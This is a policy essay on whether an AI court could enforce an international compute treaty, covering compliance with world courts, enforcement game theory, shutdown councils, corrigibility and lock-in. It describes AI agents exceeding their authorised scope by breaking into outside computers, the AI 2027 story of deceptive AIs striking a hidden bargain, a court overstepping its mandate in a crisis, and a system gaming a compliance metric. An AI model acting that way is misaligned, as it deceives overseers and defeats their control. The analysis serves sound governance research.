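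States could choose an easier measure, such as how often governments comply. A court could improve that score by ordering governments to do what they already planned to do, or by ruling against whichever side was more likely to give in. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If engineers trained each new version on the compliance figures, the training could push the court that way. Rost fears that the system might become the only one able to tell whether a measure still captured what people cared about. He accepts that people can judge bodies with a smaller advantage over them, such as central banks, even though those bodies also change the conditions they work in.

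A track record for the court's factual findings would be much easier to build. Before inspectors entered a data centre, the court could file an estimate of how many chips they would find and how long the chips had been running, which would stay sealed until the inspectors had finished counting. With 50 inspections a year, states would have about 200 results after four years, and could reasonably decide whether to believe the court about chips. They would have no track record for the court's interpretation of the term "single training run", because no inspection could confirm it.

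## What would happen when a state refused to obey

Suppose the court rules that B's two merged runs were a single run and orders B to stop using the model, but B keeps using it. B controls the data centre and the police around it. The International Court of Justice has faced this problem since its first contested case, in which it held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines off its coast. Albania refused to take part in the hearings on damages and didn't pay the sum the Court set. Britain held on to some Albanian gold that had been in Nazi hands, and the two countries didn't settle until 1992.

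Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges every member to comply with the International Court of Justice's decision in any case it is a party to. If the losing state doesn't comply, the winner can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures but doesn't have to. Any of the five permanent members can veto them.

Nicaragua turned to the UN Security Council in 1986, after winning its case against the United States over the Contra rebels. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The UN Charter makes the parties to a dispute abstain from some votes about settling it, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment under Article 94, so the United States could vote in its own case. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

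China's rejection of the South China Sea award is a closer parallel to the compute treaty, because China had consented in advance. In 1996 it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sends many disputes to compulsory arbitration. When the Philippines brought a case in 2013, China refused to take part and said the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea borders, which it was entitled to keep out of arbitration. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over much of the sea's resources had no legal basis. China called the award null and void. The convention makes no one responsible for enforcing awards. A compute treaty could likewise bring B before the court without making it obey.

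### How often states comply

Most cases involve less powerful states and attract less attention. Posner and Yoo sorted the Court's cases from 1947 to 2003 by how the Court had acquired jurisdiction.

| Source of jurisdiction | Complied | Did not comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement for one dispute | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Clause in a treaty | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Standing declaration | 4 | 6 | 40% |

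Overall, states complied in 25 of 39 cases, or 64 per cent. The data don't show whether states complied in the other 53 of the 92 disputes. Losing states seem to comply more often when they consented to the particular case, which supports Posner and Yoo's preference for judges who depend on the parties. Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, notes that scholars have long blamed the Court's weakness on its need for consent.

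But Posner and Yoo acknowledge a selection effect. States may send only simple or unimportant disputes to the Court by special agreement, and two governments that sign such an agreement have probably decided that they could accept losing. The agreement itself might then have no effect on compliance. The numbers are also so small that if two of the six states that defied the Court in the last row had obeyed, that row would match the one above it.

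*Why Comply?* (Jones, 2014) reports a much more favourable result, with no outright defiance of judgments issued after the Nicaragua case, up to December 2010. This is partly because Jones counts a state as defiant only if it rejects the judgment completely and never gives in. Nigeria at first rejected the Court's 2002 decision to give the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, but the two countries signed an agreement in June 2006, after the United States, France and Britain put pressure on Nigeria and the United Nations mediated. Jones reasonably treats this as compliance, but a four-year delay would make a ruling about an AI model almost useless.

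She also leaves out provisional measures, the orders a court makes during a case. The United States executed a German citizen in 1999 although the Court had ordered it to do everything it could to prevent the execution until the case was over. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts non-compliance with such orders at around 50 per cent of cases since 2001. Governments do, however, always send the Court a report on their compliance when it orders one. The compute treaty would depend heavily on provisional measures, because A needs B to stop a 100-day training run before it finishes, and a report from B would be little help if the run continued.

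These rates may not last. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) write in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that states increasingly bring the Court disputes arising from conflicts such as those in Gaza and Ukraine, and that this is putting growing pressure on compliance. States would presumably bring such cases to an AI world court from the start, since they are unlikely to build a superintelligence just to settle minor disputes such as those over fishing quotas.

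### What a more intelligent judge could have changed

Posner and Yoo describe ten refusals to obey the Court, and a more intelligent judge would clearly have prevented only one of them. In that case, in 1951, the Court ordered measures to protect a British oil company whose assets Iran had nationalised. Iran ignored the order, and the Court later decided that it had no jurisdiction. A judge that settled jurisdiction immediately would not have issued the order.

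A better judge could probably have done little about most of the others. India annexed two Portuguese enclaves the year after the Court confirmed Portugal's right of passage to them, and Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. A better legal argument was unlikely to change either government's mind. In the 1999 case the obstacle was partly domestic, because the state of Arizona was carrying out the execution and the US Supreme Court declined to stop it.

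A superintelligence might help more when a state is willing to carry out a ruling but can't. Jones found that an ambiguous judgment is a barrier to compliance even when both sides act in good faith. An AI court could tell B's engineers exactly which servers to switch off and in what order, and answer their questions the same day.

### How a ruling can work without force

Goldsmith (2008), in *Law for States*, sets out the usual contrast between international law and domestic law, which an executive with a monopoly on legitimate force stands ready to enforce. The contrast is weaker when a domestic court rules against its own government. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings that would end his presidency. He complied, even though he commanded the armed forces and the Court had no soldiers.

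*Adjudicating in Anarchy* (Ginsburg and McAdams, 2004) uses game theory to explain why states might obey a court that can't punish them. In one of its models, a game called Hawk/Dove, two states want the same island. If one claims it and the other backs down, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. If both back down, they share it and get 2 each, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 3. Each state therefore does better by backing down if it expects its rival to claim the island (0 rather than −3), and by claiming it if it expects its rival to back down (4 rather than 2). The two states need to expect the same outcome to avoid a fight, but they don't need to like each other.

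A public ruling can supply that expectation. If the court awards the island to B, A backs down because it expects B to claim the island, and B claims it because it expects A to back down. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point. The ruling doesn't have to be correct, and a coin toss that both sides had agreed to watch might work just as well, so a superintelligence would add little here.

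An AI court could add more to the other effect that Ginsburg and McAdams describe, in which a ruling signals what the facts are. States often respect whoever possessed a territory first but disagree about who that was. A court with a reputation for getting facts right can change what both sides believe. Ginsburg and McAdams reviewed the whole docket of the International Court of Justice and found strong support for their theory.

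The theory applies only to territory worth less than a war would cost. If fighting would leave A with 1 instead of −3, A would fight regardless of what the court ruled. The theory also doesn't explain why B would stop using its model, since B wants the model whether or not A backs down.

In the compute treaty case, a ruling would do more to co-ordinate the other members. Suppose several of them sell chips to B. None wants to stop alone, because a rival would take the order, but each might stop if it expected the rest to do so. A ruling against B would give them all a common reason to stop selling at the same time.

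### The merchant judges

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a judge could organise that kind of boycott. Their model draws on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from much of Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could promise good cloth, deliver bad cloth and never come back, and the judges had little power over someone who lived far away.

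In the model, no two merchants meet twice. Before a deal, each pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If either has one, or failed to ask, no honest trade takes place. A merchant who asked and is then cheated can complain to the judge, who awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the debt, and everyone he hopes to trade with will learn of it when they ask.

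One of their numerical examples shows why he pays. An honest deal earns each merchant 1, and cheating an honest partner earns 7, a gain of 6. Asking the judge costs a third of the honest profit, which leaves ⅔ per deal. The merchant values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, so all his future deals are worth ⅔ × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = ⅔ × 9 = 6. He will therefore pay a judgment of up to 6 to stay in business, and a judgment of 6 cancels his gain from cheating. Half the money is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining.

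Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. If that is right, the fairs are not evidence that courts can work without a state. The model still shows that a judge with only a reliable record could make cheating unprofitable under the right conditions.

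The compute treaty could copy the arrangement. The court would publish a list of states with unmet judgments, and members would sell advanced chips only to states that weren't on it. B could get off the list by obeying.

This would work less well with states than with merchants. A fair had many cloth sellers, so refusing to deal with one cost the others little. If B is one of three countries that make an essential part for chips, a boycott hurts everyone who joins it. Whoever keeps the list could also use it to threaten states. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to give honest merchants a bad record unless they pay bribes. They find that their system can survive some of these threats, but they don't show that it can survive all of them. In an AI world court, the threat could come from the people who maintain the AI.

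### When it pays to keep the treaty

A simple repeated game shows how much a better judge would help. Suppose states A and B decide every year whether to keep a treaty. Each earns R = 3 a year while both keep it and P = 1 a year once it has collapsed. A state that secretly breaks it while the other complies earns T = 5 that year. The court detects a breach with probability q. If it does, the treaty collapses for good; otherwise it survives.

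If B cheats once, it gains T − R = 2 immediately. If the court detects this, B loses R − P = 2 in every later year. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value B puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. All the later years together count for δ/(1 − δ) times as much as this one. Keeping the treaty is therefore at least as good as cheating if

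T − R ≤ q × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

If A relies on satellite pictures and has only one chance in four of detecting a breach, the threshold is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If the court detects every breach, the threshold falls to 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Suppose B's leaders see a 30 per cent chance of losing office within a year and care about nothing that happens afterwards. Their discount factor can't be above 0.7, so they would cheat if A relied on satellite pictures but comply if the court detected every breach, even though the court had no power to punish them.

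This is probably the best argument for giving an AI court a role in enforcement, because a superintelligence might be much better than people at working out what a data centre is doing from chip sales and electricity use. But the court's finding that B cheated would be of no practical use unless the other members believed it.

The court also has to avoid convicting innocent states. Suppose it wrongly found B guilty in 10 per cent of the years in which B complied. The thresholds would rise to about 0.95 when q is 0.25 and 0.56 when q is 1, because B would gain less by complying if it might lose the treaty anyway. A court that caught more cheats by convicting on weaker evidence could make the treaty less stable.

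The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that the payoffs are fixed. If the forbidden model were so powerful that T was 50, the threshold for the discount factor would be about 0.96 even with perfect detection. If the model let B prevent any retaliation, B could not be punished in later years, and no discount factor would be high enough. Detection would then have to come early enough to stop the training run. A half-trained model is worth much less to B, so a fast court would lower T as well as raise q.

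Ending the treaty also punishes A, since both states' payoffs fall from 3 to 1. After a breach, A might prefer to forgive B and keep the treaty, and B might expect this. The merchants' system avoids part of this problem because the offender can pay and return.

Penalties could also fall on companies. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, points out that private firms will probably do most AI development, so a limit on compute would in practice regulate companies and researchers. He worries about a firm that trains a forbidden model in a country with lax rules and profits from it elsewhere. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies already face fines of €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover if that is more. If the treaty's members wrote similar penalties into their own laws, B's developer could be fined in every member state where it did business,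 even if B's government protected it at home.

Pearce thinks a compute treaty should learn from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals when national courts are unwilling or unable to. Alvarez sees no clear deterrent effect from that court so far. He thinks its founding treaty may have achieved more by getting states to agree on what the crimes are and to deal with them at home. This again favours national penalties for the compute treaty. Pearce warns that even strict enforcement rules could be ineffective unless they also compel other countries to co-operate.

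### An AI that enforces the treaty itself

All these methods leave B able to cheat but are meant to ensure that it would lose more than it gained. States could instead try to make cheating impossible. *AI 2027*, a work of fiction that a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, describes how this might happen.

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI and are building up for war. On the AIs' advice, the two governments agree to replace both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the peace. Factories switch to making chips that run only Consensus-1 and show signs of any tampering, while experts from both sides watch. As the old chips disappear, both governments lose any other AI they could use to break the agreement.

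The arrangement fails because the two older systems had been deceiving their makers. Consensus-1 carries out a bargain between those systems rather than between the two countries, and the story ends with nearly all of humanity dead. The story shows how much a hidden loyalty would matter once nobody could resist the system, even if every chip ran the approved version, but it isn't evidence that any of this would happen.

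Enforcing the treaty through the chips also removes a useful kind of disobedience. If the court misreads "single training run" and B ignores the ruling, the other members can review the case and decide whether to punish B. If the court controls B's chips, its mistake takes effect at once.

### A court that can compel every state

To compel every state, a court must be able to defeat the strongest one and any allies that come to its aid. It would then have the ready means of coercion that Goldsmith attributes to a national executive, but over the whole world. Its founding treaty might limit it to disputes about compute, but no state or group of states could enforce that limit. Even if it were still called a court, it would in fact be a world government, much like Forethought's victorious AI project.

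A court that controlled only AI chips and had no army could still shut down most of a country if the country's factories, power grids and weapons all ran on AI. Those restrictions would limit the court's power much more today, because countries depend less on AI.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that reason pointed towards a single state of all peoples. He thought states would never accept one, so he proposed a voluntary federation to prevent war instead. He thought separate states, even hostile ones, were better than one power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

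Part of Kant's argument depends on the limits of eighteenth-century administration. An emperor had to rely on distant governors who might ignore him, but a superintelligence could watch every province at once and might never lose control. That would prevent the anarchy Kant predicted but make the despotism worse, because the weakness he described would also eventually have brought the despot down.

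Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a singleton could solve problems that separate states can't, such as arms races that nobody wants but nobody dares to leave. He and colleagues later suggested that the world might prefer a path to superintelligence that gives one actor a decisive advantage, to use if necessary when a failure of co-operation threatens human survival. They say this could mean central control of a dangerous technology, or monitoring good enough to intercept anyone about to use it destructively. They list such a path as one option, alongside improving existing international institutions.

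Bostrom's argument is strongest for a weapon that would kill everybody the first time a state used it. In the repeated game, threats of later punishment can protect a fishing agreement because the other states survive the first breach and can respond to it, but nobody would be left to carry out those threats after such a weapon was used. If a training run above the treaty's limit could produce one, the members would have good reason to want B stopped by force.

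A court with one narrow power to compel states could be enough. Its members could give it a switch that works only on very large training runs and require, say, two thirds of them to approve each use. The court would rule on breaches, and governments would remain responsible for the coercion. To block an order, B would then need the support of just over a third of the members. That is harder than casting a veto in the Security Council, but a great power with many allies could easily do it.

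## Appeal, correction and the power to switch the court off

States that give a court power also need a way to deal with a court that goes wrong. With human judges, they mostly accept the risk of a bad court because they want the judges to be independent. States elect the judges of the International Court of Justice but can't dismiss them. Under Article 18 of the Court's Statute, a judge loses her seat only if all the other judges agree that she no longer meets the conditions for holding it. The Court's judgments are final, and a party can ask for a revision only if it discovers a decisive new fact. A bad judge can do only limited damage, since she has one vote in fifteen and her term ends after nine years.

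AI safety researchers want something close to the opposite. They call a system corrigible if it co-operates with people who are entitled to correct it, change its goals or shut it down, even when it has reasons to resist. Nobody can yet prove that a very capable system has the aims its builders intended, so researchers want people to be able to step in.

These two aims conflict, because whoever can correct the court can also put pressure on it. If B can have the system retrained after a ruling that B calls a mistake, A has no reason to trust the next ruling. The pressure could work even if the system doesn't care about being replaced. If members replace every version that angers a powerful state, they will unintentionally select for a court that rarely angers powerful states.

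### How states disable the courts they have

The United States stopped the World Trade Organization's appeal court by blocking appointments to it, without defying any ruling. WTO members fill vacancies on the court, the seven-seat Appellate Body, by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. An appeal must be heard by three Appellate Body members, and there have been too few since December 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

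A country that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, and the ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 of these appeals, and the organisation recorded four over the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many losing countries choose not to appeal this way. By March 2026, 61 members had joined an arrangement that sends their appeals against each other to arbitration, although it had resolved only two appeals, as EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports.

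The United States regards its action as correction. It accuses the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The Appellate Body's seats are empty whether or not the accusation is right. If it is right, a member stopped an agent that had exceeded its mandate, and AI safety researchers would want the members of an AI court to be able to do the same. Otherwise, a powerful state disabled a court whose rulings it disliked.

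The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, is under pressure from the United States, which isn't a member. The United States objects to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan and its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. After sanctioning individual judges and prosecutors, it sanctioned the whole court on 9 October 2026 and gave American companies and individuals six months to stop dealing with it. La Nación's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* reports that 13 current and former staff were under sanctions by the end of November. The court had moved its annual meeting from New York to The Hague, and a medical project for victims was more than a year late because a partner had pulled out.

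Seven countries also decided to leave the court within a year. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) accepts that not all of these withdrawals can be linked to American pressure. Human Rights Watch is suing to overturn the sanctions, so it has no obvious reason to play down that pressure.

The United States wants the International Criminal Court to have power only over nationals of its member states. US sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027, according to the Reuters report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that nobody had a concrete proposal to amend the court's treaty, but that the court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". One idea is to exempt soldiers on international missions. The United States has therefore got the court's members to discuss whom the court may prosecute, even though it has no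 vote there.

Sanctions also reach companies outside the United States, which fear losing access to American banks if they don't comply. The ICC could lose suppliers of banking, technology and travel as a result, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). An AI world court would be much more exposed, because human judges can still decide cases after their court loses its software, but an AI judge can't decide anything without chips, electricity and engineers. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and a government that could order them to stop supplying the court could shut it down, even though the treaty gave it no such power. The members would need to own the hardware, keep spares and train engineers in several countries.

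On 24 July 2026, ICC members also used a formal power of removal to dismiss the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. A member of his staff had accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. In a secret ballot, 82 of the 125 member states voted to remove him, 13 to keep him and 15 abstained, according to Khaleej Times' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over allegations of sexual misconduct* (2026). His lawyer warned that the court's independence depends on protecting its officials from political or unfair removal. The United States, which had sanctioned Khan over the Netanyahu warrant, welcomed the vote. Members may have had excellent reasons to remove him, but a state that wanted him gone for bad reasons would also have voted for removal.

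The ICC's treaty does limit what anyone can gain from a removal. An absolute majority of members, at present 63, can dismiss a prosecutor. Dismissing a judge requires a recommendation from two thirds of the other judges and the votes of two thirds of the members, at present 84, so the 82 votes against Khan would not have been enough. His dismissal also did not end his cases. As Alacaci (2026) notes in *War crimes court member states dismiss chief prosecutor Karim Khan*, only the judges can withdraw or change the existing warrants.

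An AI world court could copy the higher threshold for judges, but leaving old cases alone would be harder because a fault in an AI judge might have affected every ruling it had made. A prosecutor's treatment of a colleague, by contrast, has no bearing on whether a warrant was justified. The treaty could keep the AI judge's rulings in force until human judges had reviewed them, starting with the ones that harmed the losing state most.

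### How many votes should suspend the court

Suppose the members of the compute treaty elect a council of 15 states that can suspend the court. If suspension takes four votes, B needs only three allies to suspend the court after losing its case. If it takes 13, any three council members can keep a faulty court running.

| Votes needed to suspend | Allies a losing state on the council needs | States that can block a suspension |
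|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 13 | 12 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to 15, so each vote added to the threshold means that B must find one more ally but a faulty court needs one fewer supporter to stay on. Barring A and B from the vote would help a little, because B would then need four allies instead of three to reach a threshold of four. It would also prevent a repeat of 1986, when the United States vetoed a resolution about its own case.

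A better answer is to split the power. Four states might be able to pause the court for 30 days, eight to extend the pause, and 12 to replace the system. A pause would leave existing orders in force, so B would still have to keep its model switched off and would gain little by asking for a pause. If the court had made a mistake, B would lose another 30 days' use of the model, which seems tolerable. A state that expected to lose could still ask for a pause before the ruling and continue its 100-day training run, so a human judge would need the power to issue temporary orders while the court was paused.

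Changing the system needs the strictest rule, because a pause delays a few cases, while a change to the model could affect every later one. The treaty should also apply any change only to cases filed afterwards. B could then argue for a correction it believed in, but couldn't use it to win its current case.

### Why separate checks could fail together

The council also has to know when to use these powers. Two of Mark Bovens's three parts of accountability, disclosure and justification, would help it decide. The court could publish its case files, its reasons and a log of every change to the model, and it could answer the council's questions about a ruling.

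Sanctions are harder to apply to a machine. A central banker who does badly may lose her job and her reputation, but Rost points out that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent isn't a person. The council could retrain the system or narrow its mandate, which might fix the fault, but the prospect of this might not affect how the system behaves beforehand. The council could also punish the builder by withholding payment, which would give the builder a reason to be careful but also to please the council.

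At a central bank, one of these checks can make up for weakness in another. Rost argues that an AI court's checks would fail together, because all three depend on overseers who can evaluate its work. Suppose each check has a 70 per cent chance of exposing a serious fault. If the checks are independent, the fault escapes all three only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If all three work only when the same officials understand the ruling, which happens 70 per cent of the time, the fault escapes 30 per cent of the time.

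This seems right about the court's reading of the treaty, where the council could rely on little except its own understanding. It is less convincing about facts, because inspectors can count the chips in B's data centre without understanding how the court estimated the number. Rost himself suggests limiting a system like this to areas where people can judge it by outcomes.

People might also keep a crude power to sanction the court, because they can cut off its electricity even if they don't understand how it works. But they would have trouble distinguishing a faulty court from a sound one that had made an unpopular ruling. If a council were willing to shut down the court on mere suspicion, a state that was good at spreading suspicion could get it shut down.

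### Whether the system would accept correction

Any voting rule for the council assumes that the switch works. Rost sensibly adds that the people in charge must have the abilities needed to use it. The council would have to ask the AI for help if no one else knew how to shut it down safely.

A corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could overcome. Rost describes three ways this might happen and finds a difficulty with each. The system might value being open to correction, but giving it the right values is the alignment problem again. Engineers might design limits that no system could get around, however capable, but nobody has demonstrated this at the level required. Or the system might lack the ability to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence. He also leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might decide accepting correction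 is worthwhile because it keeps people's trust.

The third way is more promising for a court than Rost allows, because a system can be very capable and still lack the means to act. An AI judge that reads case files and returns a written ruling doesn't need money, an internet connection or control of any machinery. It could still do harm by being very persuasive, and a government that relied on it for years might give it more access for convenience. An enforcing court would not have this protection, because it would need to control the chips in B's data centre.

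In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' computers during tests. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions or in the intended set-up of a test is therefore weak protection. In at least one case the company worked out only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, so a council shouldn't count on noticing a violation in time to prevent the damage.

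The incidents are not evidence that a superintelligence would resist being shut down. People could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening, and finding weaknesses in computers is a very different job from judging. But engineers can't yet guarantee corrigibility even in much less capable systems, so the treaty's members should build the physical limits first and treat corrigibility as an extra layer of safety.

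### Why a benevolent court could still dominate

Even if the court never made a bad ruling and nobody ever needed the switch, the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom would give B grounds to object. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. Republican philosophers, who think of freedom this way, often use the example of an enslaved man whose kind master never gives an order the man would object to. The man still isn't free, because he has to hope that the master stays kind.

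B would be in a similar position under a court it couldn't challenge. Even if the court treated B well for fifty years, B would still depend on its continuing to do so. Pettit thinks people escape domination by a state only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power. Rost doubts that people could have such control over a system that radically outperforms them, because the usual remedies for bad institutions don't close a gap in ability.

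Rost's objection goes too far for a court with limited means. The court's capacity to interfere with B depends on what it can physically do as well as on how clever it is. Under an advisory or binding court, B can refuse to comply and risk the other members' response, so the court has less power over B than the master has over the enslaved man. Under an enforcing court, B can't refuse, and the objection applies fully.

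Making the court corrigible doesn't remove the domination if only one state can make the corrections. If A alone could retrain the system, A could interfere with B through the court whenever it liked, and B would be subject to A instead of to the machine. Pettit's standard therefore supports giving control to a council in which no state can act alone.

B's position without the court also matters. A small country next to a large one already depends on its neighbour's goodwill, and may well be freer under a court that binds them both, even if neither fully understands it. A great power has less to gain from such a court, because it hardly depends on anyone's goodwill now.

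### How a limited mandate grows

The council's control would also weaken if the court took on more work than its treaty first gave it. Rost describes three ways this could happen.

Legislatures might extend the court's mandate voluntarily. If the court settled compute disputes quickly and well, the members might send it disputes about chip exports, then cyberattacks, then energy. Each extension could be sensible on its own, but after thirty years the court might be deciding most of the important disputes between them.

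A crisis could also extend the court's mandate without anyone's permission. Suppose the court learns that someone is about to release a dangerous model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations. This is below the treaty limit, so the court has no authority over the model, but it orders the data centre to shut down anyway, preventing a disaster. The members would probably approve the order afterwards, which would give the court a precedent for exceeding its powers.

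The third route is through unclear boundaries. B's compute depends on its chip imports, which depend on its trade policy and its electricity prices. A court that could see all these connections might conclude, in good faith, that it couldn't enforce the limit without ruling on subsidies for power stations.

Rost matches each route with a remedy. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow down voluntary extensions, rules written in advance could limit what the court may do in a crisis, and an independent body could rule on the boundaries. The European Union's experience shows how weak a boundary check can be. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a draft law belongs at a lower level of government, the European Commission has to review the draft, but it may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to strike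 and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so for lack of political support, not because the parliaments were right about the boundary.

For the compute treaty, the boundary body would need the power to cancel a ruling. It should consist of human judges, because an AI court that set the limits of its own mandate would barely be limited. The judges could often decide correctly whether a ruling fell within the mandate even if they couldn't follow the court's reasoning about the case, because they can tell a ruling about a training run from one about power stations.

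### A court that might never change

Human courts correct some of their mistakes because their judges leave. In 1966 the International Court of Justice split seven to seven on a case Ethiopia and Liberia brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, and dismissed it on its president's casting vote. By 1971 many of the judges were new, and the Court advised that South Africa's presence there was illegal. The operators of an AI judge, by contrast, could run the same version indefinitely.

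*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence could make institutions stable for at least millions of years. AI minds could store a detailed set of values, and digital error correction could allow exact copies in many places, so that no local accident would destroy them. AI systems could then carry out those values without the competing wishes for status or survival that make human officials drift from their instructions. If most of the world's economic and military powers also gave the institution the means to defend itself, it could stop anyone from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. One of the paper's examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is similar to a court that enforces a limit on compute.

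They also consider how to stop the AI systems from changing their values as they learn. An institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision, test the systems repeatedly, or have many systems with slightly different experience vote. They think it more likely than not that these methods could practically eliminate any internal drift the institution didn't want. An extreme institution could even suppress the kinds of reasoning that might change its values.

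The paper claims that such an institution would be feasible, but doesn't predict that anyone will build one. It assumes that researchers could solve alignment with enough time and effort. A court without an army would also lack the power that the third step requires. But the methods for preventing drift are much the same as those careful engineers would use to keep an AI judge consistent. If engineers had copied the Court of 1966 into a machine and restarted it for each case, it would have kept giving the 1966 answer.

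Finnveden and colleagues note that stability can also be valuable, since people who care about liberal democracy want it to last. States would want a court that interpreted "single training run" the same way from one year to the next. The court can be stable and still open to correction if it changes only when its members decide that it should. A court that nobody could change would be dangerous, and members could create one by accident if they made amendment too hard in order to stop the mandate from growing.

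### Expiry dates

An expiry date would force the members to decide whether they still wanted the court. But if renewal required consensus, one state could end the court by withholding its vote, as the United States did to the Appellate Body. A simple majority would be safer. B might still offer its renewal vote in exchange for a lenient ruling, but it would have much less bargaining power if its vote was only one of the eight required.

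The treaty could also set separate expiry dates for the court and its AI system. The court might need renewal every 20 years, while each version of the system served a five-year term. Members would choose the next version before they knew which disputes it would hear. Replacing the system regularly would restore some of the turnover that human courts get when judges retire. It would also give the builders regular chances to hide something in the model, so inspectors would have to examine each new version from scratch.

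An expiry date gives the members little control over the court if they can't manage without it. After 20 years of relying on it, governments might have few lawyers left who could argue a compute case before human judges, and the members would renew the court every time because nobody was willing to go without it. They should therefore keep sending some cases to human judges, even if the results are slightly worse.

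### Appeal to human judges

A right of appeal would let human judges reverse a ruling without changing the AI that made it. The WTO's experience suggests that a ruling should take effect if nobody is available to hear the appeal, or if the judges haven't decided it within perhaps 60 days. Appeal judges should also stay in office until members choose their successors, as judges of the International Court of Justice do.

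Human judges might make the results worse, however. Suppose the court is wrong in five cases out of 100, every case goes to appeal, and the appeal judges reverse 60 per cent of the wrong rulings. They fix three mistakes, so they improve the results only if they wrongly reverse fewer than three of the 95 correct rulings, or about 3 per cent. That limit falls as the court becomes more accurate, to about 0.6 per cent if the court is wrong in only one case out of 100.

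This is a good argument against letting human judges reopen the court's estimate of how many chips B was running, unless they find an obvious mistake. It is a much weaker argument against letting them review the legal question. When a treaty doesn't settle whether two merged runs count as one, there may be no correct answer for the appeal judges to get wrong, and the members have good reason to want people they appointed to decide. Limiting appeals to the meaning of the treaty would keep most of the court's advantage and let human judges make the final decision where that matters most.

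### Human sign-off

Members could instead require a human judge to approve every ruling before it took effect, but she might sign whatever the machine produced. British courts have trusted a faulty computer program before. Between 1999 and 2015 they convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely because an accounting program called Horizon showed money missing. English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless somebody gives them a reason to doubt it, and the defendants couldn't see inside the system. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions with a special law in 2024.

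The comparison isn't exact, because those judges and juries treated the program as evidence and weren't approving its decisions. A judge who had to approve a superintelligence's rulings would probably rely on it even more, because it would usually be right. She would also bear all the blame for rejecting a correct ruling, but could share the blame with the machine for approving a wrong one.

The council could test the judge by occasionally sending her a draft with a planted error and recording how often she caught it. Airport security systems sometimes do this to screeners, adding a picture of a fake weapon to an X-ray image to see whether they are paying attention. If the judge missed most of the errors, everyone would know that her signature meant little. Even a perfect record would show only that she could find the kind of error a person can plant.

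### Panels of different AI systems

Several AI judges could check each other without a human who understood them. Rost suggests that any workable version of his arrangement would need more than one system. The benefit depends on how independent their errors are. If three judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all err in the same cases, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. If they decide identically in half of the cases and err independently in the other half, the majority is wrong 6.4 per cent of the time.

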